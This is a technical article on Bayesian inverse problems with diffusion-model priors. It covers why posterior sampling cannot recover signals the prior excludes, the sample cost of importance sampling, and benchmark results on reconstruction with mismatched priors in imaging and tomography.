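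The same weighting could do harm when the prior does not cover the true signal. A metal implant absent from the training data would produce large differences between measured and predicted values, as a group of faulty pixels would. The robust sampler would then give less weight to the measurements that show the implant. In the one-dimensional example, the wrong prior shifts the estimate by only 0.3 because the instrument measures the signal directly and precisely. The measurement cannot correct the estimate in this way for changes in the null space.

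### Errors that remain when the prior is correct

Even without an odd observation or a wrong prior, current samplers can be far from the true posterior. Yao, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, tested eight solvers on four physics problems. They built reference posteriors with slow but reliable methods, such as drawing many candidates from the prior and weighting them by how well they fit the observation. In each problem, one solver had the lowest error for both the posterior mean and the posterior standard deviation:

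| Problem | Best solver | Error in the mean | Error in the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow through porous material | DDIS (diffusion) | 6% | 41% |
| Recovering a source from its potential | DDIS (diffusion) | 14% | 31% |
| Underground carbon storage | FunDPS (diffusion) | 14% | 30% |
| Material structure from scattered light | ES-MDA (classical ensemble method) | 13% | 20% |

The solvers estimated the uncertainty much less accurately than the mean. In sample cases from the first two problems, both DDIS and FunDPS mostly underestimated the standard deviation, which made their reconstructions look too certain. Adjusting the guidance strength didn't fix this in the source-recovery problem. Stronger guidance fitted the observations better but often made the samples too similar, and the best strength for estimating the mean wasn't the best for the standard deviation. These errors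 come from both imperfect learned scores and approximate sampling, and the benchmark doesn't separate the two.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested solvers on a Gaussian mixture with 16 dimensions and 14 measurements, for which the posterior can be calculated exactly. Some solvers missed the posterior's weaker peak. The paper quantified such failures with a discrepancy that measures how inconsistent the samples are with the posterior score. RED-Diff, an optimisation-based solver, had a root mean squared error of 1.11, about the same as the 1.13 of true posterior samples, but its discrepancy was 1.57, compared with 0.35 for the true samples.

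For real images, Qiu and colleagues calculated the discrepancy using the learned prior score, so it measures agreement with the model's posterior and can fail to detect errors in the score itself. In computed tomography from 20 views, DPS had the highest PSNR, 31.5 decibels, but a discrepancy of 2,212. DAPS, another diffusion solver, had a PSNR of 28.2 decibels and a discrepancy of 11.

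## What no reweighting of the prior can recover

A reconstruction can be wrong because the prior is wrong, even with an exact score and a perfect posterior sampler. Bayes' rule only rescales the probabilities that the prior assigns. If a kind of signal has zero probability under the prior, it also has zero probability under the posterior, however good the measurement is.

### Why zero prior probability stays zero

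Let B be a set of signals, for example all scans that show a metal implant. By Bayes' rule, its posterior probability is

P(B | y) = (1/p(y)) ∫_B p(y | x) p(x) dx.

If P(B) = 0, the integral of p(y | x) over B with respect to the prior P is zero, however large p(y | x) is on B. Dividing by p(y) still gives zero, so the posterior probability of B is also zero. The posterior is therefore absolutely continuous with respect to the prior.

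*The Bayesian Approach To Inverse Problems* (2013) proves this also for signals without an ordinary density, such as continuous functions. The proof requires a likelihood p(y | x) for almost every signal x under the prior, and a positive p(y). Only data carrying infinite information could change the probability of something to which the prior assigns a probability of one.

Gaussian noise on a finite list of readings meets both conditions because it keeps p(y | x) above zero everywhere. Bayes' rule therefore returns a posterior even when every signal in the prior fits the reading badly, and that posterior never completely rules out anything the prior allows.

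A noiseless instrument is a special case, because an exact reading of one pixel leaves only the images with that pixel value, and a continuous prior gives this set zero probability. *On the well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems* (2019) calls problems with such noise distributions degenerate, because the usual theorem gives no valid posterior. One can still condition on the reading y, and for any set of images B, the average of P(B | y) over the readings that the prior predicts is still P(B). If P(B) is zero, then P(B | y) is zero for all of these readings, except perhaps some with total probability zero.

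### Weights, rewards and particles

Importance weighting draws samples from the prior and weights each one, for example by p(y | x). Like Bayes' rule, it can't assign probability where the prior has none, because the weights are finite.

The limit also applies when somebody steers a model toward a reward r(x), for example how strongly a designed molecule binds to a protein. The usual goal is a distribution q with a high average reward that stays close to the model's distribution p:

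maximise E_q[r] − κ KL(q‖p), with κ > 0.

The solution is q*(x) = p(x) e^(r(x)/κ)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Mattar and Freedman (2026), in *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors*, derive it from the identity

E_q[r] − κ KL(q‖p) = κ log Z − κ KL(q‖q*).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q, and the second is largest when q = q*. If q puts any probability where p has none, KL(q‖p) is infinite and no finite reward can offset it. As κ shrinks to zero, q* concentrates on the highest rewards *within the support of p*. Bayes' rule is the case with r(x) = log p(y | x) and κ = 1.

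*A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) treats guidance, reward tilting and reinforcement learning at sampling time as versions of this change of measure. Retraining the network may not avoid the limit either. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) gives the same formula for the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so a network that reached this optimum would only have reweighted its original distribution.

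Particle methods run many samples, called particles, in parallel. Each particle accumulates a weight as it moves, and the sampler periodically copies particles with large weights and drops those with small ones. With enough particles, the weighted samples match the target distribution, but that target is still a reweighted version of the model's distribution.

Combining several models can widen the support. Mattar and Freedman's method can sample from mixtures and products of pretrained models, among other combinations. A mixture can produce any signal that at least one model allows, while a product can produce only signals that every model allows. Neither can produce a signal that all the models rule out.

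### Three priors and a true value of 8

Three small examples show how differently a wrong prior can affect estimates as data accumulate. In each, the true value is 8, every measurement has Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the measurements average exactly 8. In the third, the signal has two coordinates, each with a N(0, 1) prior, and their correlation is 0.9. The instrument measures only the first coordinate, and the table shows the estimate of the second.

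| Prior | Estimate after 1 measurement | After 99 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | 4 ± 0.71 | 7.92 ± 0.10 | 8 ± 0 |
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | 0.86 ± 0.14 | 0.9986 ± 0.0014 | 1 ± 0 |
| Correlated pair, second coordinate | 3.6 ± 0.77 | 7.13 ± 0.45 | 7.2 ± 0.44 |

The figures after ± are posterior standard deviations.

With the normal prior, n measurements with average ȳ give a posterior with mean nȳ/(n + 1) and variance 1/(n + 1). One measurement of 8 gives N(4, ½), centred halfway between the prior mean and the measurement. The prior counts as much as one extra measurement of 0, so after 99 real measurements it has only 1% of the weight in the posterior mean. The prior was centred far from the true value but gave it positive density, so enough data could correct the error.

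The uniform prior gives zero probability to everything above 1. Within the interval, the likelihood rises steeply toward the upper end, so the posterior concentrates just below 1, at a distance that is roughly exponential with mean 1/(7n). More data therefore narrow the posterior around a wrong value. After 99 measurements it is about 70 times narrower than the posterior from the normal prior, but its error is 7, compared with 0.08 for the normal prior.

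A diffusion model that has memorised its training set behaves like the uniform prior over the training images. Conditioning on a measurement can only redistribute probability among those images, and if the measurement is precise, most of the probability usually goes to the image that fits it best.

### What the instrument doesn't measure

The correlated pair's prior has positive density everywhere, including at the true signal. The pair still fails, because the data contain no information about the second coordinate beyond what the first implies.

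Suppose the instrument measures the first coordinate exactly and reads 8. The prior's conditional distribution for the second coordinate is N(0.9 × 8, 1 − 0.9²) = N(7.2, 0.19). If the true second coordinate is 8, the estimate of 7.2 is good. If it is 0, the estimate is off by 7.2 (16.5 posterior standard deviations), and if it is −8, the estimate is off by 15.2. All three signals produce the same reading and therefore the same posterior.

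The same thing happens in any linear inverse problem. Split the signal into a part u that A measures and a part v in its null space. Since p(y | x) depends only on u,

p(u, v | y) ∝ p(y | u) p(u) p(v | u),

and dividing by the posterior for u leaves p(v | u, y) = p(v | u). The measurement can change the probabilities of different values of u, but given u, the null-space part keeps its prior distribution.

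For the same reason, the data may not reveal that the prior is wrong. Wang and Bouman checked this on a mixture of 100 Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions with 250 linear measurements. When they shifted the means of the Gaussians only in directions that did not affect the measurements, the probability of the observation, p(y), was the same for every size of shift, so these priors could not have been distinguished by how well they fit the data.

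Taking a different kind of measurement would help, but improving the existing kind would not. Suppose the true second coordinate is 0 and the instrument now takes 100 readings of it, each with noise variance 1. If the readings average 0, combining them with N(7.2, 0.19) moves the estimate from 7.2 to 0.36.

### Learning the prior from many observations

If one observation can't correct the prior, perhaps a large collection can. Rozet, Lanusse and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diffusion Priors from Observations by Expectation Maximization*, train a diffusion prior on incomplete, noisy measurements alone. They start with a rough prior and repeat two steps:

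1. Draw signals from the posteriors of many observations, using the current prior.
2. Train a new prior on those signals.

Let q(y) be the distribution of the actual observations and p_k the prior after k rounds, so that the subscript counts rounds here instead of noise levels. With unlimited data, exact posterior sampling and perfect training, one round gives

p_{k+1}(x) = ∫ q(y) p_k(x | y) dy = p_k(x) ∫ q(y) p(y | x)/p_k(y) dy,

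where p_k(y) is the probability that the current prior assigns to the observation, and the second equality is Bayes' rule. The last integral is a growth factor. It is above 1 for signals that explain the observations better than the current prior does on average, and below 1 for the rest.

No round can recover a signal that the starting prior excludes. If p_k gives a set B zero probability, so does each posterior p_k(x | y), and so does their average p_{k+1}. The rounds never lower the average log-probability of the observations, but they can only reach priors that the starting one already covers. Rozet and colleagues warn about this and recommend a conservative starting prior for scientific work. They start with a broad Gaussian, and later rounds remove regions that are inconsistent with the observations.

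Suppose every true signal is of type B, and an instrument identifies the type correctly 80 per cent of the time. If the starting prior gives B a probability of one in a million, the first round multiplies that probability by 3.25, and after 13 rounds it is about two thirds. But if B starts with a probability of zero, it stays at zero after any number of rounds.

A real training set makes this difference less clear. With one posterior sample for each of 10,000 observations, the first round's training set has a 97 per cent chance of containing no signal of type B. A new prior that fitted such a set exactly would give B zero probability, and the exact updates could never raise it above zero.

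Expectation-maximisation also has the null-space problem. If every observation uses the same linear A, the growth factor depends on x only through the measured part u, so p_{k+1}(v | u) = p_k(v | u). No number of observations of the first coordinate would remove the correlation of 0.9 in the example. Rozet and colleagues avoid this problem by varying A between observations. In one test, the signals lay on a curve in five dimensions, and each of 65,536 observations recorded two random projections of a signal. After 32 rounds, two-dimensional views of the learned distribution were close to those of the true distribution. In theory, the distributions of all one-dimensional projections determine the full distribution.

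### When a network breaks the rule

A prior trained without any handwritten 4s can still learn to generate them from noisy observations. In *Tackling the Problem of Distributional Shifts*, Barco, Adam and colleagues (2024) trained their starting prior on handwritten digits without any 1s or 4s. The true signals contained no 1s or 6s. The observations were noisy images of these true digits, distorted as if by a gravitational lens, and each of four rounds used 60,000 observations.

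The 6s disappeared after the first round, but the 4s took several rounds to emerge. At first the model reconstructed true 4s as 9s, and the share of 9s in its samples rose, then fell as the model began to produce 4s. Sample quality declined overall, and some samples were hard to identify as any particular digit.

This departs from exact expectation-maximisation in at least two places. The posterior sampler is approximate, so the measurement can pull a sample toward a shape that was absent from the old training set, where the learned score is an extrapolation. The network then trains on these samples and generalises from them, which can shift more probability toward that shape. The next round starts from a prior that is already closer to a 4.

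The result may also be consistent with the rule. The starting network may have given a tiny probability to shapes like a 4, such as a 9 with an open top, and the rounds may then have amplified that probability. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Either way, success depends on how the network behaves where it had no training examples. A 4 resembles a 9, so a small extrapolation was enough, but a metal implant may not resemble anything in a set of ordinary scans. Barco and colleagues prove that, with exact updates, each new prior fits the observations better, but note that the priors needn't converge to the true distribution. The observations don't constrain what the network adds in the null space, so a better fit doesn't show that those additions are correct.

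Fine-tuning a network on a single observation also departs from exact Bayesian updating. Wang and Bouman point out that the fine-tuned network may no longer represent the score of any coherent prior, and that its architecture largely determines how it changes. Such methods can improve a reconstruction, but Bayes' rule no longer justifies the result.

### The cost of importance sampling

Where the prior does cover the truth, reweighting works in principle. In practice, the number of samples it needs can be impossibly large. Let w(x) be the weight of a sample and define

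ρ = E_p[w²]/(E_p[w])²,

which is 1 when all weights are equal and grows as they become more uneven. It equals one plus the χ² divergence of the target from the prior. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, prove that, for any quantity that stays between −1 and 1, the mean squared error of an estimate from N weighted samples is at most 4ρ/N. The theorem requires the target to be absolutely continuous with respect to the prior and ρ to be finite.

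Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that about e^KL samples are necessary and sufficient if the logarithm of the density ratio varies little around its average under the target. Here KL is the KL divergence of the target from the prior. With far fewer samples, the estimate is likely to be badly wrong for some quantities.

In the first of the three examples, the prior is N(0, 1) and the posterior after 99 measurements is N(7.92, 0.01). Here ρ is about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ and e^KL is about 2.5 × 10¹⁴. Evaluating the formula for the posterior takes a moment, but getting the same answer by reweighting samples from the prior would take hundreds of trillions of draws.

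Higher dimension makes this worse even when the prior is right. For independent coordinates, KL divergences add and values of ρ multiply. Suppose each coordinate follows N(0, 1) and the instrument measures it once with noise variance 1. Averaged over observations generated from this prior, the KL divergence is ½ log 2 per coordinate, so d coordinates need about 2^(d/2) samples. That is about 10¹⁵ for 100 coordinates and 10⁴⁶² for a small colour image. With far fewer samples, one typically gets nearly all the weight.

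The number of pixels isn't what matters, however. Agapiou and colleagues measure the difficulty of a linear Gaussian problem by an effective dimension,

Σ_i λ_i/(1 + λ_i),

where λ_i is the prior variance divided by the noise variance in the i-th measured direction. A precisely measured direction counts as almost 1 and an unmeasured one as 0. If k directions have λ = 100 and the instrument barely measures the rest, ρ is at least roughly 100^(k/2). This gives 10⁵ for five directions, which is manageable, and 10⁵⁰ for fifty. For signals with infinitely many dimensions, such as continuous functions, the effective dimension is finite exactly when the posterior is absolutely continuous with respect to the prior for almost all observations.

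Importance sampling from the prior is practical in high dimension when the data constrain only a few directions and the observation isn't too surprising. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) studies how the required sample size grows as the noise shrinks, the prior gets wider or the dimension rises. Particle methods can reduce the computation by spreading the reweighting over many steps, but the particles still have to reach the region where the posterior is concentrated.

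### Does a learned prior really have zero probability anywhere?

One can object that none of this applies to diffusion models, because the stochastic sampler can reach every point. On this view, a learned prior strictly speaking gives no region zero probability, and the uniform prior on [−1, 1] is an oversimplification.

Nicoli and colleagues consider the same objection for normalizing flows, which turn noise into data through an invertible function. They agree that these models have full support in theory, but point out that a vanishingly small density is effectively zero for any finite number of samples. If the model's density is less than ε times the target's throughout a region S, then N samples all miss S with probability at least about 1 − εN P(S), where P(S) is the target's probability of S.

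If a model gives a region a probability of one in a million, there is a 99 per cent chance that 10,000 samples all miss it. A 95 per cent chance of at least one hit takes about three million samples. Suppose the measurement is ten million times as probable for signals inside the region as for those outside. The exact posterior then gives the region a probability of 91 per cent, but the 10,000 weighted samples will almost certainly give it zero.

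The weights may not reveal the failure. In an example from Chatterjee and Diaconis, the proposal is uniform over a large number of items, and the target puts about half its probability on one item and spreads the rest evenly over the others. With a million items, 10,000 draws have a 0.99 probability of missing that item. If they do, all the weights are equal, and the usual diagnostic, the effective sample size (1/Σw_i² for normalized weights), takes its maximum value of 10,000 even though the estimate misses about half of the target's probability.

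The objection is still correct about the exact posterior. Under the N(0, 1) prior, values above 7.5 have a total probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and 99 measurements raise it to almost 1. A guided sampler can also reach such a region without having to land there by chance, but it must then rely on the learned score where training examples were sparse.

The tiny probabilities a network gives to unfamiliar regions are unreliable. Two networks with nearly the same training loss could give the same region probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹². The measurement above favours the region by a factor of ten million, so exact Bayesian updating would raise its probability to 91 per cent under the first network but only 0.001 per cent under the second.

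## How much reconstruction suffers under a mismatched prior

A wrong prior does harm only where the measurement doesn't fully determine the image, so the size of the harm in practice can't be predicted from theory alone. Two studies measured it, and their results seem to conflict. *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that a diffusion model trained on bedrooms reconstructs human faces almost as well as one trained on faces. *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems* (Denker, Hertrich and Neumayer, 2026) found that most diffusion priors trained on the wrong images reconstruct walnuts less accurately than a method from 1992 that needs no training.

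Both studies report PSNR, which equals −10 log₁₀ of the mean squared error when pixel values lie between 0 and 1. If PSNR drops by 1 decibel, the squared error rises by 26 per cent. A drop of 3 decibels roughly doubles the error, and a drop of 10 multiplies it by ten.

### Faces from a model trained on bedrooms

Jia and colleagues hid 70 per cent of the pixels in photographs of 256 × 256 pixels, choosing the pixels at random, and added slight noise to the rest. They treated the diffusion model as a fixed function G that turns starting noise z into an image. Then they searched for the noise whose image best fits the visible pixels:

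minimise ‖A(G(z)) − y‖² over z.

The search has to differentiate through the whole sampler, so they cut the sampler to three deterministic steps. Without a measurement, such a short sampler produces only a rough, blurry image. They call a prior weak if it has this defect, if it was trained on the wrong kind of images, or both.

The search fixes the length of z at about 443 so that it matches the typical length of Gaussian noise in 196,608 dimensions. It also holds out a tenth of the visible pixels and tracks the error on them, which rises once the search begins to fit the noise in the other nine tenths. It returns the latest of the few iterations with the lowest held-out error.

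The table gives the average PSNR over 100 test images of each kind. The DPS row uses a full 1,000-step model trained on the same kind of image as the target.

| Prior | Faces | Bedrooms | Churches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, 1,000 steps, with DPS | 31.98 | 27.97 | 24.15 |
| Trained on faces, 3 steps | 33.78 | 27.78 | 23.56 |
| Trained on bedrooms, 3 steps | 32.76 | 28.88 | 24.22 |
| Trained on churches, 3 steps | 32.62 | 28.66 | 24.93 |

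Among the three-step models, training on the wrong dataset lowers reconstruction accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 decibels. The bedroom model reconstructs faces 1.0 decibel less accurately than the face model, but 0.8 decibels more accurately than DPS.

That last comparison reflects the solvers more than the priors. The search usually takes 1.5 to 3 times as much computation as a DPS run, and extra computation improves its accuracy but does little for DPS. When Jia and colleagues gave both methods about 1,000 network evaluations and a face-trained model, DPS was slightly ahead, with 32.27 decibels against 31.86. With 3,000 evaluations, the search reached 34.13, while the best of three DPS runs reached 32.36.

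As a separate control, Jia and colleagues ran a similar search method using a network with random, untrained weights, which reconstructed the faces at 29.09 decibels. The bedroom model scored 3.7 decibels higher than this, and the face model only another 1.0 higher. The comparison is rough because the untrained network has a different architecture, but it suggests that most of the face model's gain over the untrained network was not specific to faces.

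### When measurements outweigh the prior

To explain such results, Jia and colleagues prove a theorem about a single observation with many measured values. They model the prior as a mixture of M Gaussians,

p(x) = Σ_j w_j N(x; μ_j, τ² I).

Each centre μ_j stands for a candidate clean image, τ is the spread around it, and w_j is its probability. Different priors have the same candidates and differ only in the weights. If the instrument is linear and its noise has variance η², candidate j has the misfit

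s_j = ½ (y − Aμ_j)ᵀ (η² I + τ² AAᵀ)⁻¹ (y − Aμ_j),

and its posterior probability is proportional to w_j e^(−s_j). Let j* be the candidate with the smallest misfit, and let J be a candidate drawn from the posterior. The theorem bounds the chance of drawing any other one:

P(J ≠ j*) ≤ C M e^(−δ₀ m).

Here m is the number of measured values. The gap between the best and second-best misfit, divided by m, is at least δ₀ > 0. Under the prior's weights, no candidate is more than C times as probable as another.

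The proof divides the posterior probability of each other candidate by that of the best one. Each ratio is at most C e^(−δ₀m), and the proof sums all M − 1 of them.

The number of measurements usually determines whether the bound is useful, because it appears in the exponent. Suppose there are a million candidates, C is 10 and δ₀ is 0.01, and the images are 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values per pixel. Random inpainting with 30 per cent of the pixels visible gives about 60,000 measured values, and the bound is about 10⁻²⁵⁴. In 16-fold super-resolution, the measured image is 16 × 16 pixels, which gives only 768 values. The bound is then about 4,600, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

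The limit on the weights means that the theorem doesn't cover missing support. A bedroom prior can make faces extremely rare, and with 60,000 measurements the bound would still be tiny even if C were 10²⁰⁰. But if the prior gives faces a weight of zero, no finite C exists and the theorem doesn't apply. It can still be applied to the remaining candidates, and if one bedroom fits clearly better than the others, the posterior concentrates on it. This is the mixture version of the uniform prior example, in which the posterior never reached the true value of 8, however many measurements arrived.

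The gap δ₀ also depends on having the right image among the candidates. To check that the gap exists, Jia and colleagues masked a photograph from a collection of faces and compared its visible pixels with every image in that collection. With pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, the squared difference per pixel was on average 0.22 larger for the second-best face than for the best. But the collection contained the target photograph, which naturally fitted best, so the test supports the assumption for a prior that already includes the true image. In a collection of bedrooms, two bedrooms might fit a face about equally badly.

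So the theorem doesn't fully explain the bedroom result. The search doesn't use the weights and accepts any image that G can produce, however improbable. The bedroom model can therefore reconstruct faces without giving them a useful probability, just as the dog model could encode and decode human faces.

### Shared local structure

Jia and colleagues offer a second explanation, which concerns the pixels the instrument doesn't record. They generated 100 images from each of several models and measured how strongly pixel values correlate at different distances:

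| Distance in pixels | Faces, 3 steps | Faces, 20 steps | Bedrooms, 3 steps | Bedrooms, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 32 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

A model trained on bedrooms and one trained on faces thus learn similar short-range smoothness, which is most of what is needed to fill in a pixel from its neighbours. When 70 per cent of pixels are hidden at random, 94 per cent of the hidden ones have at least one visible pixel among their eight neighbours. Priors built from small image patches rely on similar local regularities.

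This evidence is only suggestive. The curves omit edges, textures and everything else that correlations between pairs of pixels can't capture, and the experiment didn't vary local structure while holding the rest of the prior fixed.

### Large holes, tiny images and heavy noise

Both explanations predict poor reconstruction when the hidden pixels form one large block. Jia and colleagues tested this by cutting square holes into photographs of churches. The table's first column gives the hole's width as a share of the image's width.

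| Width of the hole | DPS, trained on churches | Search, trained on churches | Search, trained on faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25.00 | 25.28 | 22.42 |
| 40% | 22.28 | 22.31 | 19.20 |
| 50% | 19.38 | 19.09 | 16.81 |
| 60% | 17.72 | 17.27 | 15.35 |

Training on faces instead of churches lowered reconstruction quality by 2.9 decibels for the smallest hole, which covers 9 per cent of the pixels, but by only 1.4 decibels when 70 per cent of the pixels were hidden at random. In the largest hole, the face-trained model generated something that looks like part of a face.

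A lack of measurements can't be the reason, because the largest hole leaves 64 per cent of the image visible, or about 126,000 measured values, twice as many as in random inpainting. The problem is the gap δ₀. Two candidates that differ only inside the hole have the same misfit on the visible pixels for any m. Local correlation doesn't help much either, because the middle of the hole is about 77 pixels from the nearest visible pixel.

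In 16-fold super-resolution, nearly all methods failed. DPS with a matched prior still produced realistic churches, while the weak priors produced blurry and inconsistent ones. The face-trained model also began to add face-like shapes.

Noise has a similar effect to missing data. Jia and colleagues repeated random inpainting of faces with more noise on the visible pixels:

| Standard deviation of the noise | DPS, matched | Search, matched | Search, mismatched | Cost of the mismatch |
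|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 31.98 | 33.78 | 32.62 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 30.12 | 33.39 | 32.08 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 26.93 | 30.41 | 28.38 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 24.45 | 26.30 | 23.86 | 2.4 |
| 1.0 | 22.42 | 20.52 | 16.88 | 3.6 |

At the highest noise level, the mismatched search was 5.5 decibels behind DPS. The low-noise finding that a weak prior can match a full-strength one therefore doesn't hold at that level.

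### Walnuts seen through the wrong prior

Denker and colleagues studied X-ray tomography of walnuts. Their main test of mismatch used projections from 128 angles with moderate noise. They still tested on walnuts but retrained each method on one of three other sets of images: CT scans of human organs, artificial pictures made of up to 70 ellipses, or photographs of faces.

Their untrained baseline, total variation, minimises

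½‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x),

where R(x) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It favours flat regions with sharp edges. A learned regulariser replaces R with a function trained on images. The smallest one, WCRR, has 10,000 parameters, and a larger one, LSR, has about four million. The diffusion priors have about 80 million.

Among the diffusion solvers, DPS and RED-diff follow the gradient of the misfit. DiffPIR repeatedly denoises the image, solves a small optimisation problem to fit it to the data, and adds noise again. PnP-Flow works much like DiffPIR but uses a flow-matching model.

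The results in decibels, by training set, were as follows:

| Method | Human scans | Ellipses | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation (untrained) | 28.51 | 28.51 | 28.51 |
| WCRR | 29.66 | 29.04 | 29.01 |
| LSR | 29.48 | 26.53 | 30.16 |
| DiffPIR | 24.85 | 27.11 | 29.20 |
| PnP-Flow | 25.51 | 26.33 | 26.65 |
| RED-diff | 25.08 | 26.07 | 27.93 |
| DPS | 21.63 | 25.50 | 24.58 |

DPS, RED-diff and PnP-Flow performed worse than total variation with all three mismatched training sets. WCRR performed better than total variation with all three, while DiffPIR did so only when trained on faces.

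Even when trained on walnuts, the correct data, DPS reached only 27.61 decibels, which is below total variation, so the wrong prior only partly explains its poor results. PnP-Flow shows the harm from a wrong prior much more clearly. It reached 33.11 decibels when trained on walnuts, and its results were between 6.5 and 7.6 decibels lower with the wrong training sets.

All four generative methods did worst when trained on human scans, even though these come from the same kind of instrument as the walnut images. A prior from the same imaging technique therefore isn't necessarily a close match. A possible reason for the poor results, which the study doesn't test, is that human scans contain scanner noise and the large networks learned to reproduce it.

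Reconstructions that fit the data well still had these errors. Denker and colleagues divided each reconstruction's squared misfit by the value expected for the true image, so that a ratio near 1 is normal. With a prior trained on human scans, PnP-Flow had a ratio of 0.93 and DiffPIR 0.89, yet both were at least 3 decibels less accurate than total variation.

Denker and colleagues suspect that large models are more sensitive to mismatch because they can reproduce their training images closely. The results of training on ellipses fit this idea. LSR turned walnuts into patches of constant brightness, whereas the tiny WCRR could not learn ellipses well enough to impose them on the reconstruction. But the methods also differ in how they train the prior and use the data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size. The variety of the training images also matters, since LSR did better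 after training on faces than on ellipses.

A much broader prior didn't solve the problem. Denker and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 3.0 with "a computed tomography image of a walnut" and obtained 27.78 decibels, less than total variation or DiffPIR trained on faces achieved.

### Three types of inverse problem

How much a prior has to contribute depends on what the measurement leaves undetermined. Denker and colleagues measure this ambiguity by the largest distance between any two plausible images that agree with the data to within the noise. They divide linear problems into three types, with no sharp boundaries between them.

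| Type | What the data determine | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I, ill-conditioned | Everything, if there were no noise | Deblurring with a known blur, low-dose CT from all angles |
| II, identifiable | Several images fit, but only one is plausible | Random inpainting, CT from few angles, mild super-resolution |
| III, non-identifiable | Several different plausible images fit | Large holes, extreme super-resolution, CT from a limited range of angles |

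Reducing the noise shrinks the remaining freedom in types I and II, but much of that freedom remains in type III even with perfect data. The two large failures that Jia and colleagues report, on big holes and 16-fold super-resolution, are both type III.

In type II problems, the null space is not empty, so identifying the one plausible solution requires knowledge of what real images look like. A solver with the wrong prior may choose a different solution. For example, a problem may be identifiable with a prior for walnuts, but a solver whose prior covers only ellipses can still reconstruct the wrong image.

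The types alone don't explain the disagreement either. Walnut tomography from 128 angles lies between types I and II, but diffusion priors did badly there. Jia and colleagues also did well on 4-fold super-resolution of faces, which Denker and colleagues place in type III. The model trained on bedrooms reached 30.34 decibels, compared with 31.27 for the model trained on faces.

### Invented structure and blur

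With only 8 or 16 angles, walnut tomography becomes a type III problem. Diffusion methods trained on walnuts produced sharp images whose fine structure barely resembled that of the real walnut, although several of them fitted the data. The regularisers produced blurred images.

Invented content is easier to see when the prior is mismatched. When Denker and colleagues cut a hole in a photograph of a cat and used priors trained on human faces, DiffPIR filled the hole with part of a human face, while WCRR and LSR filled it with a smooth, obviously unrealistic patch.

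They argue that blur is less harmful than false detail in science and medicine, because anyone looking at a blurred image can tell that information is missing, while a sharp false detail looks like a real finding. If a scan leaves a small region undetermined, a blurred patch may prompt a second scan, but an invented healthy structure could hide a tumour.

Squared error also favours blur. Suppose a hidden spot is equally likely to have brightness 0 or 1. A grey value of 0.5 always gives a squared error of 0.25. Picking 0 or 1 at random gives a squared error of 1 half the time, or 0.5 on average, so its PSNR is 3 decibels lower than that of the grey value. Neither method can determine the true brightness, but the random pick looks as if it has.

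The ranking can reverse when the same results are judged by realism. LPIPS, for which lower is better, compares two images by the features that a trained classification network extracts from them. In 4-fold super-resolution of animal faces with priors trained on human faces, DPS had the best LPIPS of all methods (0.438) but the lowest PSNR of the diffusion solvers (21.97 decibels). A plug-and-play version of LSR, trained on general photographs, had a worse LPIPS (0.614) but a higher PSNR (23.92 decibels).

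Preferring blur is wrong for some tasks. Someone who removes a lamp post from a holiday photograph wants a convincing background, and no regulariser in the study could supply one. Denker and colleagues agree that such tasks need a generative prior.

If the prior is right and the sampler is accurate, drawing many posterior samples instead of one can expose invented details, because they change from sample to sample. But if the prior was trained only on human faces and the image being reconstructed is of a cat, every sample might show a human face.

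### Matched priors in science, and borrowed ones

The effect of a mismatched prior has to be measured against how well the solvers work without a mismatch. *DM4CT* (Shi, Pelt and Batenburg, 2026) compared ten diffusion methods with seven others on tomography, using priors trained separately for each dataset. On medical scans from 40 angles without noise, DPS reached 30.75 decibels and a total-variation method reached 30.57. With 80 angles and considerable noise, DPS had a clear advantage, with 27.81 decibels against 25.39.

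Results on real measurements were less favourable. For rock samples scanned at a synchrotron, a powerful X-ray source, DPS reached 27.52 decibels from 200 projections but only 16.47 from 100, while the total-variation method stayed at 28.0 in both cases. With 60 projections, DPS rose to 19.50. Fewer projections should make reconstruction harder, so this rise suggests that the solver was unstable or badly tuned. Researchers who tested DPS only with a mismatched prior might have blamed the prior for the drop at 100 projections.

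*InverseBench* (Zheng, Chu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 methods on problems from five fields, including seismology, fluid dynamics and black hole imaging. Diffusion priors were generally more accurate than traditional methods, but they were slower and needed more memory. According to Denker and colleagues, a key finding of the benchmark is that diffusion priors are strongly biased toward their training distribution and often miss unexpected features.

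Jia and colleagues tested a mismatched prior on one of these problems, reconstructing images of black holes with a prior trained for an unrelated scattering problem. Accuracy fell from 26.15 to 18.06 decibels with DPS and from 24.15 to 20.10 with their own search method. The search method lost the least accuracy, but its drop of about 4 decibels was still far larger than its drop on photographs. It also did worse on a physical measure of how well the image agrees with the telescope data.

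### What explains the different results

The fairest comparisons change only the training images and keep the task and solver fixed. Both studies include such comparisons, and their results conflict much less than the headline results do.

| Task | Solver | Wrong training images | Loss in decibels | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 70% of pixels hidden at random | Search over noise | Bedrooms | 1.0 | Jia and colleagues |
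| Faces, nonlinear blur | DPS | Bedrooms | 1.3 | Jia and colleagues |
| Churches, 9% of pixels hidden in one block | Search over noise | Faces | 2.9 | Jia and colleagues |
| Black holes | Search over noise | Scattering objects | 4.1 | Jia and colleagues |
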